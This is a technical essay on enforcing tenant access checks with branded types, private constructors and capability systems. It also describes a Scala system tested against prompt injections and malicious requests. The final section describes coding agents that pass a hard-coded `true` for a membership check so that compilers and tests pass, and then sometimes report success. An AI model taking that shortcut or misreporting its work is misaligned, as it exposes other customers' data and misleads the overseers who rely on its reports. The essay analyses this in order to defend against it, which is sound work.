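*Ghosts of Departed Proofs* (Noonan, 2018) generalizes the brand into a name that any value can have. A value of type `a` with the name `n` has the type `a ~~ n`, where `n` exists only in the types. A programmer can then use `n` in other types to state facts about that particular value.

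Noonan's first case study merges two sorted lists in a single pass, which gives nonsense unless both lists are sorted in the same order. In his version, the sorting function takes a named comparison function and returns a list of type `SortedBy comp`, where `comp` is that name. The merge function requires a comparison function and two lists whose types all mention the same `comp`.

The technique fails if callers can choose the names. Noonan shows a version in which a programmer gives the name `Simon` to two comparison functions, one ascending and one descending. The merge compiles and returns 1, 2, 3, 3, 2, 1. The flaw is the same as in `isMember`, except that the caller now claims without support that two things are identical. Noonan's actual function, `name`, uses a callback as `brand` does. The callback has to work for any name, so its author can't pick one, and the compiler reports that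 `name1` doesn't match `name`.

Noonan's interface for maps, which store values under keys, addresses the problem most similar to the tenant problem. Looking up a key normally returns either a value or "nothing". On Hackage, Haskell's public package archive, he found over 2,000 places where programmers look up a key and apply a function that crashes if the result is "nothing". In his interface, `member` tests whether a key is in the map and, if so, returns the key with a type that refers to the map's set of keys. The new lookup function accepts only such a key and a map with the same key set, so it always returns a value.

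Later in the paper, Noonan separates proofs from the values they describe, so a proof is its own value and its type can refer to several names. A type such as `Proof (Member u t)` could then mean that the user named `u` belongs to the tenant named `t`. This is the relation R from the soundness condition, written as a type. Client code can combine existing proofs by the rules of logic, but only the library's author should be able to introduce new facts.

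Applied to tenants, a small Haskell interface could look like this:

```haskell
type role Tenant nominal
type role TenantAccess nominal
type role Invoice nominal

newtype Tenant t       = Tenant TenantId
newtype TenantAccess t = TenantAccess UserId
newtype Invoice t      = Invoice InvoiceRow

withTenant    :: TenantId -> (forall t. Tenant t -> IO r) -> IO r
checkAccess   :: Tenant t -> AuthenticatedUser -> IO (TenantAccess t)
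findInvoice   :: Tenant t -> InvoiceId -> IO (Invoice t)
exportInvoice :: TenantAccess t -> Invoice t -> IO Spreadsheet
```

The module keeps the three constructors private. The `type role` lines stop client code from changing one `t` into another with Haskell's built-in conversion function. `withTenant` supplies the fresh brand, and `checkAccess` and `findInvoice` stop with an error if their query finds nothing. The mix-up of Acme and Globex now looks like this:

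```haskell
withTenant acme $ \a ->
  withTenant globex $ \g -> do
    access  <- checkAccess a alice
    invoice <- findInvoice g invoiceNumber
    exportInvoice access invoice        -- does not compile
```

`access` has the brand of `a` and `invoice` has the brand of `g`, so the compiler rejects the last line. If the handler looks up the Globex invoice with `findInvoice a`, the line compiles, but the query searches Acme's invoices and finds nothing. As in `CheckTenantAccess`, this depends on the tenant condition in the SQL. Without that condition, `findInvoice` would put Acme's brand on a Globex invoice.

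### Which languages can express a brand

The essential feature is a callback that must work for every possible type, with the choice left to the function that calls it. Kiselyov, posting as oleg (2004), in *Eliminating Array Bound Checking through Non-dependent types*, showed that standard Haskell needs only this one extension. erdeszt, in *Ghosts of departed proofs in scala*, ported Noonan's technique to Scala. Other widely used languages vary:

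| Language | How to get a fresh brand | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Haskell | A callback with `forall` in its type | Nested callbacks |
| OCaml | The same, with the callback inside a record | A record type for each kind of callback |
| Rust | A callback that works for every lifetime, the compiler's label for how long a reference stays valid | The author must stop the compiler from treating two lifetimes as interchangeable |
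| Java | An interface with a generic method | Callers must write a class or a named method, because Java's short function syntax doesn't work here |
| TypeScript | A generic callback | Each branded type needs an extra field that mentions the brand, because the compiler ignores unused parameters |
| Go | None, because a function passed as an argument can't have type parameters of its own | The program has to compare identifiers at run time |

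A Go programmer can add a type parameter to `TenantAccess`, but the caller then chooses it, which brings back the problem of `Simon`.

Even in languages that support the technique, the code gets harder to write. Kiselyov and Shan concede that their callback style produces "ungainly code", though they see that as a reason for better syntax rather than an obstacle. *Ghosts of Departed Proofs Convenience* removes some of the nesting in Haskell with a wrapper type and a pattern for unpacking it, but requires further language extensions. Noonan describes another burden, this one for the library's author. Someone who adds a key to a map will want to keep using the old keys, so the library has to provide a function that converts them, and the author has to guess which conversions users will need.

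There is little evidence on whether the effort is worthwhile in a large program. Norman Ramsey considered trying Noonan's technique in GHC, the main Haskell compiler, to guarantee that certain map lookups succeed. Richard Eisenberg, another GHC developer, told Ramsey (2022) that he had tried once or twice to add more static checks to GHC's source code and found that it took a lot of effort for little benefit. He hadn't tried Noonan's technique, so his remark is only a warning about the general approach.

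Most requests to a web service concern a single tenant. For those, a guard value that contains its own identifiers, with a comparison in the constructor, gives most of the protection in any language. Brands are more useful in code that handles several tenants at once, such as a support tool or a program that moves data between customers. However, their error messages may be less helpful to a coding agent. "Expected a `TenantAccess`" identifies what is missing, but a mismatch between two invented type names doesn't show that the invoice belongs to another tenant.

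### When the fact stops being true

A branded position stays valid because its array never changes length. The maps in Noonan's paper never change either. Adding a key produces a new map whose key set has a new name, so a proof about the old key set remains true. But an administrator can delete a row from a membership table while guard values based on it are still in memory. A `TenantAccess` made at ten o'clock shows only that Alice was a member then. Security engineers call the period between checking a condition and relying on it the gap between time of check and time of use.

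Consider one morning at Acme:

- **10:00:00** Alice opens the invoice page. `CheckTenantAccess` finds her membership and creates a guard value.
- **10:04:50** She starts a large export, which reads invoices in batches for half a minute.
- **10:05:00** An administrator removes her from Acme.
- **10:05:10** The export is about to read its next batch.
- **10:06:00** Alice requests another invoice.
- **10:12:00** She requests one more.

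How much she can read after 10:05:00 depends on how long the service relies on a guard value:

| Design | Batch at 10:05:10 | Request at 10:06 | Request at 10:12 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One guard value for the whole login session | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed |
| Guard value expires after ten minutes | Allowed | Allowed | Refused |
| New guard value for each request | Allowed | Refused | Refused |
| Second check before each batch | Refused | Refused | Refused |

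#### Short lifetimes

If a guard value lasts ten minutes, a removed member keeps access for at most ten minutes, and for five on average if removals fall at random within that period. In exchange, a user who sends 60 requests in ten minutes causes one membership query instead of 60. Cedar calls a user's roles and groups "relatively stable", which is an argument for reusing them. But the rare removals matter most, because the company may have just dismissed someone or learned that a laptop was stolen.

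The compiler can't enforce an expiry time, because whether a value has expired depends on when the code runs. The trusted module has to store the expiry time in a private field and check it in every function that accepts the value. The guard value should also expire no later than the login token, so that it doesn't outlast the login it came from.

#### One request or one transaction

Creating a new guard value for each request is simple to explain and closes most of the gap, because most requests finish in well under a second. What the constructor reads matters as much as how often it runs. ai-tool-guard's *Multi-Tenant Policies*, an example from a small library for restricting access to AI tools, builds its guard for each request and looks up the user's tenant details each time a tool runs. But those details can come from a login token, in which case a new guard value may contain old information.

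Someone also has to keep the value inside the request. A Go program still compiles if a handler puts a `TenantAccess` in a global variable or hands it to a background task. A brand partly prevents this. In the Haskell interface above, the type of the callback's result, `r`, can't contain `t`, so the callback can't return a `TenantAccess t` directly. If the service calls `withTenant` once per request, the value usually disappears when the request ends. A programmer can still get it out in a wrapper that hides the `t`, or start a background thread that keeps using it.

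Haskell's `ST`, which gives a computation temporary memory cells, closes both routes. Every operation on a cell also has the brand in its type and can run only inside the computation that created the cell. Noonan credits `ST` as the inspiration for his names. According to Kiselyov and Shan, the Haskell database library Takusen uses the brand technique to ensure that any operation on a database session receives a valid session handle. A web service could treat its invoice functions the same way, but the brand would limit only where code can use the value, so Alice could still lose her membership in the middle of a request.

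A database transaction, a group of operations that the database applies as a unit, doesn't automatically help with that. In PostgreSQL's default mode, each query in a transaction reads whatever other users had committed when that query began. The membership query can find Alice's row, the administrator can then delete it, and the invoice query in the same transaction will still return the invoice. In a stricter mode, every query in the transaction reads the same fixed state of the data. The two results are then consistent, but a long export keeps reading the data as it was at 10:04:50. The transaction can also lock the membership row, which makes the administrator's deletion wait until the transaction ends. Locking suits short operations that change something, such as approving a payment.

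#### A second check at the moment of use

Checking again before each batch would stop Alice's export at 10:05:10. A gap of a few milliseconds remains between the second check and the read. The service can remove that gap by making the check part of the query that fetches the data:

```sql
SELECT i.* FROM invoices i
JOIN memberships m ON m.tenant_id = i.tenant_id
WHERE i.id = $1 AND i.tenant_id = $2 AND m.user_id = $3
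```

The query returns the invoice only if it belongs to the given tenant and the given user is a member of that tenant, and PostgreSQL checks both conditions against the same state of the data. If the invoice has moved from Acme to Globex since the service created the `ResourceAccess`, the query doesn't return it.

The guard value is still useful with this query. The function that runs the query should take a `ResourceAccess` and read all three numbers from it, so that an agent writing a new handler can't supply another user's number. The type ensures that the handler has gone through the login and tenant steps, and the query ensures that the answer is current. This adds one table lookup per read, which is usually fast if the table has an index on user and tenant. For an ordinary web service, a reasonable default is to create a new guard value for each request and include a membership condition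 in the queries for sensitive data.

A job that runs later needs to check access again when it starts. Suppose an agent moves Alice's export into a queue that runs at night. By then her login token has expired, so the job can't repeat the login step, and storing the afternoon's `TenantAccess` in the queue would preserve a permission that she may have lost. Instead, the trusted module can write a job record with the user and tenant numbers from the guard value. When the job starts, a constructor for jobs reads that record and queries Alice's membership again to check whether she may still have the export. It doesn't need her login token because the record shows that she was logged in when she asked for the export.

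No check can recall data that has already left the service. If Alice downloaded a spreadsheet at 10:04, she still has it after 10:05.

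## Keeping unverified constructors out of reach of other code

A verified constructor protects nothing if other code can create values of the same type without calling it. Whoever writes a guard type has to find and block every other way to create its values, and how far that is possible depends on the programming language. The design goes back to theorem provers, which are programs that check mathematical proofs.

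### Theorems as a protected type

In 1972 Robin Milner and his colleagues at Stanford wrote a theorem prover called LCF. Gordon's *From LCF to HOL* describes two weaknesses. LCF kept every proof in memory, which limited their size, and users couldn't easily add to its fixed set of proof commands. Milner moved to Edinburgh around 1973 and started on a successor. To save memory, the new program would carry out the steps of a proof but keep only the resulting theorem. Gordon compares this to a lecturer with a small blackboard who rubs out the start of a proof to make room for the end.

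But once the steps are gone, a theorem is just a formula with a label on it, and a bug anywhere in the program could attach the label to a false formula. Milner prevented this with an abstract type, a type whose internal structure only its own module can see. A toy version in OCaml, a descendant of the language he designed for the purpose, might start like this:

```ocaml
module Kernel : sig
  type theorem
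  val axiom        : formula -> formula -> theorem
  val modus_ponens : theorem -> theorem -> theorem
  val statement    : theorem -> formula
end
```

`axiom` takes any two formulas A and B and returns the theorem "A implies that B implies A", which is always true. `modus_ponens` takes two theorems, checks that they have the forms "A implies B" and A, and returns the theorem B. `statement` lets other code read a theorem, but no function turns an arbitrary formula into a theorem. Every theorem in the program therefore comes from axioms through the rules, so it has a proof even though the program didn't keep that proof. Each rule is a verified constructor, and the type has no unverified ones.

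The abstract type also let users safely add proof commands, written in Milner's new language, ML. A faulty command might fail or prove something useless, but it couldn't return a false theorem, so nobody had to review commands for that error. A team that lets an agent write request handlers needs the same protection, so that a bad handler may be useless but can't construct an unverified membership.

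Paulson (2022), in *The de Bruijn criterion vs the LCF architecture*, stresses that an LCF-style prover needs a strongly typed language with abstract types. Under the alternative, the de Bruijn criterion, the prover writes out each proof in full so that a small, separate program can check it. Nobody can recheck an LCF theorem that way. A `TenantAccess` has the same limitation. It contains a user and a tenant but no record of the query, so anyone who doubts it has to run the query again.

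The rules can also be wrong. HOL, a later prover that reused LCF's code, has rules for defining new symbols. Gordon writes that the first versions of these rules seemed "obviously correct" until Mark Saaltink and Roger Jones independently noticed that a definition could make the logic inconsistent. A user could define a symbol as equal to a statement that was true for some types and false for others, and then prove that true equals false. Extra conditions on the rules fixed the problem, and Andrew Pitts wrote informal proofs that definitions could no longer make the logic inconsistent.

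### A small kernel and a large sandbox

Kiselyov and Shan, whose brands tie an array position to its array, credit Milner with the underlying idea and extend it from logic to ordinary programs. In their approach, the programmer writes a small trusted module, called the kernel, that enforces one safety condition. The rest of the program, called the sandbox, can be large and complicated.

Kiselyov and Shan's simplest kernel does the same job as King's `NonEmpty`. Its function `indeed` labels a list if it isn't empty. To prove the kernel safe, they compare two small languages, Strict and Lax, that differ in a single typing rule. Strict lets a program attach the label "nonempty" only to a list that visibly consists of a first element and a rest, while Lax allows the label on any list, including the empty one. Strict is safe, but its rule is hard to add to an existing language. The unsafe Lax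 is easy to reproduce in OCaml or Haskell, where the module that defines a wrapper can put anything inside it.

Their theorem states when a Lax program is as safe as a Strict one. It assumes that:

1. the whole program passes the type checker;
2. the kernel follows its specification, so that `indeed` labels a list only if it has an element;
3. no code outside the kernel attaches the label, which the module system ensures by keeping the constructor private.

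The program never tries to take the first element of an empty list, whatever the sandbox code does. Sandbox code that never attaches the label uses only rules that the two languages share, so it corresponds to a well-typed Strict program that runs through the same steps. Kiselyov and Shan used the Twelf proof checker to prove that well-typed Strict programs never fail in this way.

The same soundness condition applies to tenants. If `CheckTenantAccess` runs the right query and nothing else can create a `TenantAccess`, no handler that compiles can call a function that requires a `TenantAccess` without a successful membership lookup. The theorem covers only this safety condition, not correctness in general.

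The second assumption is harder to satisfy for tenants than for lists. Kiselyov and Shan's kernels contain no recursive functions and at most simple arithmetic, even in an example where the surrounding program does an intricate text search. A kernel for tenant access contains SQL and signature checks. Kiselyov and Shan concede that a kernel that varies between applications and changes over time is harder to trust than a type system with stronger built-in rules, and they offer only "optimistic speculations" in reply. One is that programmers can formally verify a small kernel even where verifying the whole application is infeasible.

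### Object capabilities

Kiselyov and Shan also describe their types as capabilities, a term from operating system design for unforgeable references. Their example of the can and the can-opener relies on such references. Code can get a capability only by creating it, receiving it from other code or having it in its starting environment. In the object-capability model, capabilities are ordinary objects in a program, and code that holds one needs no other permission to use it.

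In this style, the membership check would return an object with an `Export` method and private fields holding the tenant number and a database connection. A `TenantAccess` is evidence for another function to examine, whereas this object reads Acme's invoices itself. A handler without the object has no `Export` method to call. A blank copy of the object is also harmless because it has no database connection.

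Both designs fail if the handler has another route to the data. In many web services, any file can import the shared database connection and run its own query without a `TenantAccess`. Object-capability languages remove such routes by letting code access files, networks and databases only through objects it receives. A Go team can remove some of them by keeping the database connection and its password in the trusted module and exporting only functions that require a guard value.

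The same technique can narrow a broad permission. In Haskell, code that needs a random number usually gets the general type for input and output, which also allows it to overwrite files. Kiselyov and Shan instead pass the code an abstract type and one action, which generates a random number, so the code can't affect the outside world in any other way.

### How seven languages hide a constructor

The theorem's third assumption implicitly depends on the programming language. Lax has no casts, reflection or uninitialised variables, so code that never mentions the label can get a labelled value only from the kernel. Most languages have at least one such escape hatch, a feature that lets code create or alter a value without going through its constructor.

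| Language | What hides the constructor | What can still create or alter a value |
|---|---|---|
| Go | Lowercase field names, private to the package | Zero values; JSON decoding, which can leave a value blank; the `unsafe` package |
| TypeScript | A `private` constructor, or an extra field whose key the module doesn't export | Type assertions with `as`; the type `any`; object spread |
| Rust | Private fields, visible only in the defining module and modules nested inside it | `unsafe` code; derived `Default` and `Deserialize` |
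| Haskell | An export list that names the type but not its constructor | `undefined`; `unsafeCoerce`; Template Haskell; derived `Read` and `Generic` |
| Kotlin | A `private` constructor | The `copy` method of data classes; deserialization; reflection |
| Java | A `private` constructor in an ordinary class | `null`; deserialization; reflection |
| Python | Nothing, since a leading underscore is only a convention | Direct calls; `dataclasses.replace`; `pickle`; assignment to fields |

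Some of these hatches are open only because the author of the guard type opened them, usually for convenience. Kotlin's data classes are an example. The compiler gives each one a `copy` method that duplicates a value and changes chosen fields:

```kotlin
data class TenantAccess private constructor(
    val principal: AuthenticatedUser, val tenant: TenantId)

val other = access.copy(tenant = globex)
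```

The constructor is private, but in the language's original design `copy` is public, so the last line turns Alice's genuine access to Acme into access to Globex. Since version 2.0.20 the compiler has warned about this mismatch, and the `@ConsistentCopyVisibility` annotation makes `copy` as private as the constructor. An ordinary class has no `copy` method, so it is the simpler choice for a guard type. Java's nearest equivalent to a data class is the record. Its main constructor must be at least as visible as the record itself, so a public record can't hide it.

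The Kotlin mistake is also possible in TypeScript, even without a generated method. If a guard type is a plain object type with a secret extra field, the expression `{...access, tenant: globex}` copies all of Alice's fields, including the secret one, and replaces the tenant. The compiler accepts the result as a `TenantAccess`. It rejects the same expression if `TenantAccess` is a class with a private field, because the type of the copied object leaves out private fields.

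Deserialization, which rebuilds a value from stored text or bytes, is another way to construct a guard type. If `TenantAccess` is a Rust type that derives `Deserialize`, any code in the program can create one from JSON without a lookup. Java's built-in serialization creates objects without running their class's constructor. People add these features for ordinary reasons, such as caching a value. As with Alice's overnight export, it is safer to store the plain numbers and check membership again later.

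Client code can use the other escape hatches without the author's help, so the defence has to be a rule about client code. In Rust, the line `#![forbid(unsafe_code)]` makes the compiler reject every `unsafe` block in a crate, Rust's unit of compilation. If the trusted module is in a separate crate, the handlers' crate can include this line even if the trusted module needs `unsafe`. TypeScript's compiler has no such setting, but the linter typescript-eslint can ban type assertions and flag uses of `any`, including the `any` that the standard JSON parser returns. Java's module system stops reflection from reaching private members of another module unless that module opens the package containing them. But many Java applications don't use modules, and in those, reflection can reach private constructors in any of the application's classes.

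TypeScript's checks also disappear at run time, because the compiler strips out the types. JavaScript's own private fields, whose names start with `#`, remain at run time. If trusted code reads one from an object the class didn't build, the program stops with an error.

Haskell has a subtler gap because the value `undefined` belongs to every type, so client code can pass it to `exportInvoice` as the `TenantAccess`. Evaluating `undefined` crashes the program, but Haskell evaluates only what it needs. If `exportInvoice` never evaluates that argument, the export goes ahead. Kiselyov and Shan limit their claims to values that finish evaluating, which excludes `undefined`. `exportInvoice` can close the gap by using the user number inside the guard value, which forces Haskell to evaluate it.

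Python cannot stop code from reaching an unverified constructor in the same process. A type checker can report suspicious calls, but a program can run without being checked. A team that needs an enforced boundary can put the trusted module in a separate process and give only that process the database password.

### An empty `TenantAccess` in Go

Brooks's remedy was to make the raw constructors private to their package. Go also offers a way to restrict access to them without changing the generated code. If a package is inside a directory called `internal`, only code within that directory's parent can import it. If the generated guards are in `access/internal/guards`, the package `access` can call `NewTenantAccess` and export `CheckTenantAccess`, but a handler outside the `access` directory can't import the raw constructor.

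Even then, a handler can contain this:

```go
var empty access.TenantAccess
list, err := invoices.List(ctx, empty)
```

The code compiles. Go sets a variable declared without a value to the zero value of its type, which is 0 for numbers, `false` for booleans and the empty string for text. In a struct, it does this for every field, including private ones. `empty` is therefore a `TenantAccess` for user 0 and tenant 0, created without running a constructor.

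Code can also end up with an empty `TenantAccess` by accident, without that declaration. `CheckTenantAccess` returns `TenantAccess{}` along with its error, so a handler that ignores the error continues with an empty guard value. In Go, looking up a missing key in a map of guard values also returns an empty one. JSON decoding ignores private fields, so decoding any JSON object into a new `TenantAccess` succeeds and leaves it empty, unless the type defines its own decoding.

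Often no tenant has the number 0, and the query finds no invoices. But some services use 0 for system-wide records. The problem is worse with the database library GORM. When a programmer passes query conditions as a struct, GORM leaves out every field with a zero value, so a search for invoices with `TenantID: 0` has no tenant condition and returns every customer's invoices.

One repair is to add a field that only the constructor sets, and to let other packages read the tenant only through an accessor, a method that returns a private field:

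```go
type TenantAccess struct {
    principal AuthenticatedUser
    tenant    TenantID
    checked   bool
}

func (a TenantAccess) Tenant() TenantID {
    if !a.checked {
        panic("TenantAccess did not come from CheckTenantAccess")
    }
    return a.tenant
}
```

`CheckTenantAccess` sets `checked` to `true` after the query succeeds. In an empty value, `checked` is `false`, so the accessor panics and stops the request. Go's standard web server logs the panic and keeps serving other requests, but a panic in a background task ends the whole program. Returning an error would avoid the panic, but a caller who ignored the error would still get tenant 0. Callers can't supply `checked` themselves, as they could with `isMember`. Code inside the trusted package can still read `a.tenant` directly, so whoever writes that code, human or agent, has to remember to use the accessor.

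The alternative is a sealed interface. An interface in Go is a type that lists methods, and any type with those methods satisfies it. If one of the methods has a lowercase name, other packages can't define it themselves:

```go
type TenantAccess interface{ sealed() }

type tenantAccess struct {
    principal AuthenticatedUser
    tenant    TenantID
}

func (tenantAccess) sealed() {}

func TenantOf(a TenantAccess) (TenantID, error) {
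    t, ok := a.(tenantAccess)
    if !ok {
        return 0, errors.New("not a genuine TenantAccess")
    }
    return t.tenant, nil
}
```

A handler can refer to the interface `TenantAccess` but not to the structure `tenantAccess`, so it can't declare an empty structure. If it declares an empty interface value, it gets `nil`, and `TenantOf` returns an error. `TenantOf` should check that the value is a `tenantAccess` instead of calling a method on it, because Go lets a structure embed an interface and inherit its methods, including `sealed`. A handler could wrap Alice's genuine value in its own type, with a method that reports a different tenant. The wrapper satisfies the interface, but `TenantOf` rejects it because it isn't a `tenantAccess`. Reflection can still produce an empty `tenantAccess` from a genuine one, and adding the `checked` field covers that case.

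Every guard type in the chain needs the same protection, because an empty `AuthenticatedUser` is as easy to declare as an empty `TenantAccess`. Both repairs detect an empty guard value only when the program runs, so a coding agent won't learn of one unless a test reaches it.

### Safe Haskell

Zero values are part of Go, and no setting removes them. Some other languages have a restricted mode that turns off escape hatches. GHC, the main Haskell compiler, has had one called Safe Haskell since 2011. A module marked `Safe` can't use Template Haskell, which runs code during compilation and can reach hidden constructors. It also can't import `unsafeCoerce`, which changes a value's type without a check. The compiler guarantees that such a module can't access constructors that other modules keep private.

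In Safe Haskell, a safe module may import only modules that the compiler has found to be safe or that their author has marked `Trustworthy`. This label is for modules that use unsafe features internally but offer an interface that their author considers safe. The compiler doesn't check that the interface is safe, but reviewers can use the label to find the modules they need to check. Safe Haskell doesn't remove `undefined`, and it doesn't stop the author of a guard type from deriving `Read`.

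Safe Haskell also makes a function's type more informative. In Leonard's (2023) example, a function takes an integer and returns text. If the program uses Safe Haskell, a reader can tell from the type alone that the function only returns text and doesn't, for instance, delete a file. Leonard adds that someone still has to audit all the code that performs input and output.

### Scala with tracked capabilities

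*Tracking Capabilities for Safer Agents* (Odersky, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) applies a similar restricted mode to code that AI agents write. Its system, TACIT, is for agents that carry out tasks by writing short Scala 3 programs instead of calling tools one at a time. A server compiles each program and runs it only if it passes the type checker. The design treats the agent's model as a possible attacker. It treats any text the agent reads the same way, because a web page or file may contain a prompt injection, which is text that tries to give the agent new instructions. The design trusts the Scala compiler, the runtime and a library of functions that the agent's programs use to reach files, other programs and the network.

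In this library, access to a file is an object capability. Capture checking, an experimental feature of Scala 3, adds to each value's type the set of capabilities the value can use. A function from text to text that uses no capabilities has the type `String -> String`. A function that writes to the file `out` has the type `String ->{out} String`, and the compiler won't accept it where the program requires `String -> String`.

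TACIT uses this difference to protect secrets. When an agent's program reads a file from a protected directory, it receives a `Classified[String]`, a wrapper that it can't open. The wrapper's `map` method applies a function to the text inside and wraps the result again, but it accepts only functions without capabilities:

```scala
val secret = readClassified("key.txt")
secret.map(key => key.length)       // compiles
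secret.map(key => out.write(key))   // does not compile
```

Opening the wrapper requires another capability, `CanAccess`, which serves as a guard value. A user with the right clearance may hold one, but the agent doesn't and can't make one. If the agent prints a classified value, it sees only asterisks, while the user sees the real text on a separate channel. When a task requires understanding the text, the program can send the wrapped value to a second, trusted language model, which returns a wrapped answer.

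Capture checking also limits how long a program can keep a capability. A program gets access to a directory inside a callback, much as `withTenant` supplied a brand. A `withTenant` callback can return a function that still uses the guard value, because the function's type needn't mention the brand. In Scala, the type of such a function lists the capabilities it captures, so the compiler rejects a callback that returns it.

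All of this would fail if the agent could use a cast to make a function look as if it had no capabilities. TACIT therefore compiles the agent's code in what Odersky and colleagues call safe mode, which has six restrictions:

1. no unchecked type casts or pattern matches;
2. no features from Scala's module of unsafe capability operations;
3. no annotations that switch off the compiler's checks;
4. no reflection at run time;
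5. capture checking always on, with changes to data tracked and with `null` allowed only where a type says so;
6. no use of global objects or functions unless they are themselves safe.

A library author can exempt a module from safe mode's restrictions with the annotation `@assumeSafe`, which corresponds to `Trustworthy` in Haskell. For example, a cache of a function's earlier results changes hidden data, which safe mode would forbid, but other code can't observe the change. The author has to verify this by hand or with a formal proof. Safe mode can't forbid exceptions, since even a division by zero raises one, so the library catches them at run time and turns them into ordinary values that it can wrap.

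#### What the tests found

Odersky and colleagues tested the protection on a sample software project with a directory of secrets, including access keys and confidential documents. They paired each of 12 user tasks with each of 10 prompt injections and added 11 requests that were themselves malicious. Five of these asked for secrets directly, and six used a pretext, such as an administrator's emergency. Each model ran all 131 trials twice, once with the secrets wrapped and once with them in plain text.

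| Result | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | MiniMax M2.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Leaks with wrapping | 0 of 131 | 0 of 131 |
| Leaks without wrapping, prompt injections | 0 of 120 | 3 of 120 |
| Leaks without wrapping, malicious requests | 2 of 11 | 8 of 11 |
| User tasks completed with wrapping | 99.2% | 90.0% |
| User tasks completed without wrapping | 83.3% | 88.3% |

The rows without wrapping show how much depended on the model's own training. They cover two models from early 2026, and newer models may do better or worse. The zeros in the first row are less surprising, because the agent never received the secret text and the compiler rejected programs that tried to extract it. The zeros show that the library worked as designed against attacks Odersky and colleagues wrote themselves, but not how it would hold up against someone searching for a compiler bug.

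Wrapping didn't reduce the number of completed tasks. Sonnet completed fewer tasks without it. Odersky and colleagues think this may be due to their set-up, since the model often ran out of turns or time and sometimes stopped to warn the user about an injection.

Odersky and colleagues also ran TACIT on AgentDojo, an existing set of prompt-injection tests that covers banking, office work, the messaging service Slack and travel. With two other models, Gemini 2.5 Pro and o4-mini-high, one of 1,926 attacks counted as a success. In that trial the agent booked the correct hotel but quoted a review in which the attacker had recommended another one, and the test checked only whether the other hotel's name appeared. The results for usefulness are less favourable. With o4-mini-high, TACIT completed 53 per cent of the office tasks and 48 per cent of the Slack tasks, while CaMeL, an earlier defence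 that tracks data while a program runs, completed 81 and 69 per cent. Odersky and colleagues describe TACIT's usefulness results as comparable to CaMeL's.

A second experiment tested whether writing typed Scala makes agents worse at their work. On τ²-bench, which simulates customer service for an airline and a shop, three models (gpt-oss-120b, MiniMax M2.5 and DeepSeek V3.2) scored 0.8 to 3.7 percentage points higher with Scala than with ordinary tool calls. The Scala version gave them more structured results and compiler errors to work from, which may explain the gain. On SWE-bench Lite, a set of 300 real software problems, MiniMax M2.5 solved 41.7 per cent with Scala and 43.3 per cent without, a difference of five problems.

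Between 0.3 and 8 per cent of the Scala programs on τ²-bench needed a retry, depending on the model and domain, and those that did needed fewer than 1.4 retries on average. Agents forgot, for example, that a value could be `null`, or that a dollar sign has a special meaning inside some Scala strings. They read the compiler's message and corrected the code.

#### What the type checker doesn't cover

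Odersky and colleagues claim only that the agent's programs stay within their permissions, not that its answers are correct. TACIT also doesn't prevent leaks through timing. A function inside `map` could run longer if the secret starts with a certain letter, and the agent could measure the delay. Researchers have machine-checked proofs for the type system underneath capture checking, but they don't yet have a proof that safe mode as a whole provides its guarantees.

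External programs are a larger gap. Once a Scala program starts another program, the type checker no longer controls what happens, and the only protection left is the list of commands the agent may run. Odersky and colleagues recommend keeping that list short and adding a conventional security sandbox, an isolated environment with limited access to the machine. Such a sandbox can't replace the type checker. If it lets an agent read a private file and contact its cloud model, it won't stop the agent from sending the file's contents to the model.

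For coding agents, the protection also depends on which code the checker covers. In the SWE-bench test, the agent's Scala programs edited Python projects, and TACIT checked the Scala but not the Python those programs wrote. An agent could likewise use a safe Scala program to add a Go handler that passes `true` for `isMember`. To protect a tenant's data with this checker, the team would have to write the handlers in Scala and compile them in safe mode as one of the gates.

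## What AI agents do when an unverified route is open

In Brooks's published example, any file in the program can call `NewTenantAccess`, so a coding agent can get a `TenantAccess` by querying the membership table or by writing `true`. No published study appears to have measured how often agents do each. The indirect evidence comes from agents that write proofs, edit TypeScript or work against a test suite, where they can also either do the work or merely assert the result.

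### How a type error leads to `true`

Consider again the agent that adds an invoice export. To clear the compile error it needs a `TenantAccess`, which `NewTenantAccess` returns. The handler already has a user and a tenant number, so only the boolean is missing. Any of these edits removes the error:

```go
// Edit A
access, err := NewTenantAccess(user, tenant, true)

// Edit B
access, err := NewTenantAccess(user, tenant, user.IsActive())

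// Edit C
isMember, err := memberships.Contains(ctx, user, tenant)
if err != nil {
    return err
}
access, err := NewTenantAccess(user, tenant, isMember)
```

Edit A passes a constant, and edit B passes the answer to a different question. Only edit C looks up the membership. The usual gates treat all three alike:

| Gate | A: `true` | B: active account | C: membership query |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compiler | Passes | Passes | Passes |
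| Audit of the guard module | Passes | Passes | Passes |
| Test with a member of the tenant | Passes | Passes | Passes |
| Test with an active user from another tenant | Fails | Fails | Passes |

The audit passes because the agent hasn't touched the guard module. Only the last test distinguishes C from the others, and someone has to think to write it. If the agent writes the tests along with the handler, the obvious test is one in which a member exports an invoice. An agent that thinks to test a non-member has probably also thought to include the query.

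Edit A is also the easiest to write, because it fits on one line and needs no database connection. An agent that searches for existing calls may find examples of it, since unit tests for invoice functions often create a `TenantAccess` with `true` to avoid setting up a database. The agent can make this edit without intending to deceive anyone, because the compiler reported a missing value and the edit supplies one.

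The loop can increase the share of unverified calls even if the agent usually tries the query first. Suppose 95 per cent of its attempts use the query and 5 per cent use `true`. Half the attempts with the query fail a gate, perhaps because the test database has no membership table, while `true` always passes. If the agent retries until something passes, out of every 1,000 attempts, 475 pass with the query and 50 pass with `true`. Unverified calls make up 50 of the 525 accepted edits, or 9.5 per cent, almost twice their share of the attempts. This assumes that a failure doesn't change what the agent tries next. If failures make the agent more likely to give up on the query, the share is higher.

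Types do stop some shortcuts. *LACUNA* (2026) describes a system in which a model fills gaps in Scala programs. In one example, the model returned `null` where the program required text, and the compiler rejected it under Scala's stricter rules for `null`. The compiler also rejected a function that named the colours red and green but left out blue. The `null` case differs from edit A because `null` isn't a text value under those rules, whereas `true` is a valid boolean.

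### Ignorance, pressure and planted instructions

An agent may write `true` for quite different reasons, and the reason determines what would prevent it.

The agent may not know what the argument means. The name `isMember` doesn't show which code has to check membership, and in many web services a shared login layer runs before every handler. An agent could reasonably assume that this layer has already checked membership and that the argument passes on the result. A clear comment or a verified constructor with an obvious name would help.

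An agent may also know what the argument means and write `true` anyway, because its attempts at a query keep failing and its task is to get the gates to pass. It may mention this in its final report or just report success. Better documentation does little to stop an agent from doing this. The agent needs a query that works, or permission to stop and report that it couldn't finish.

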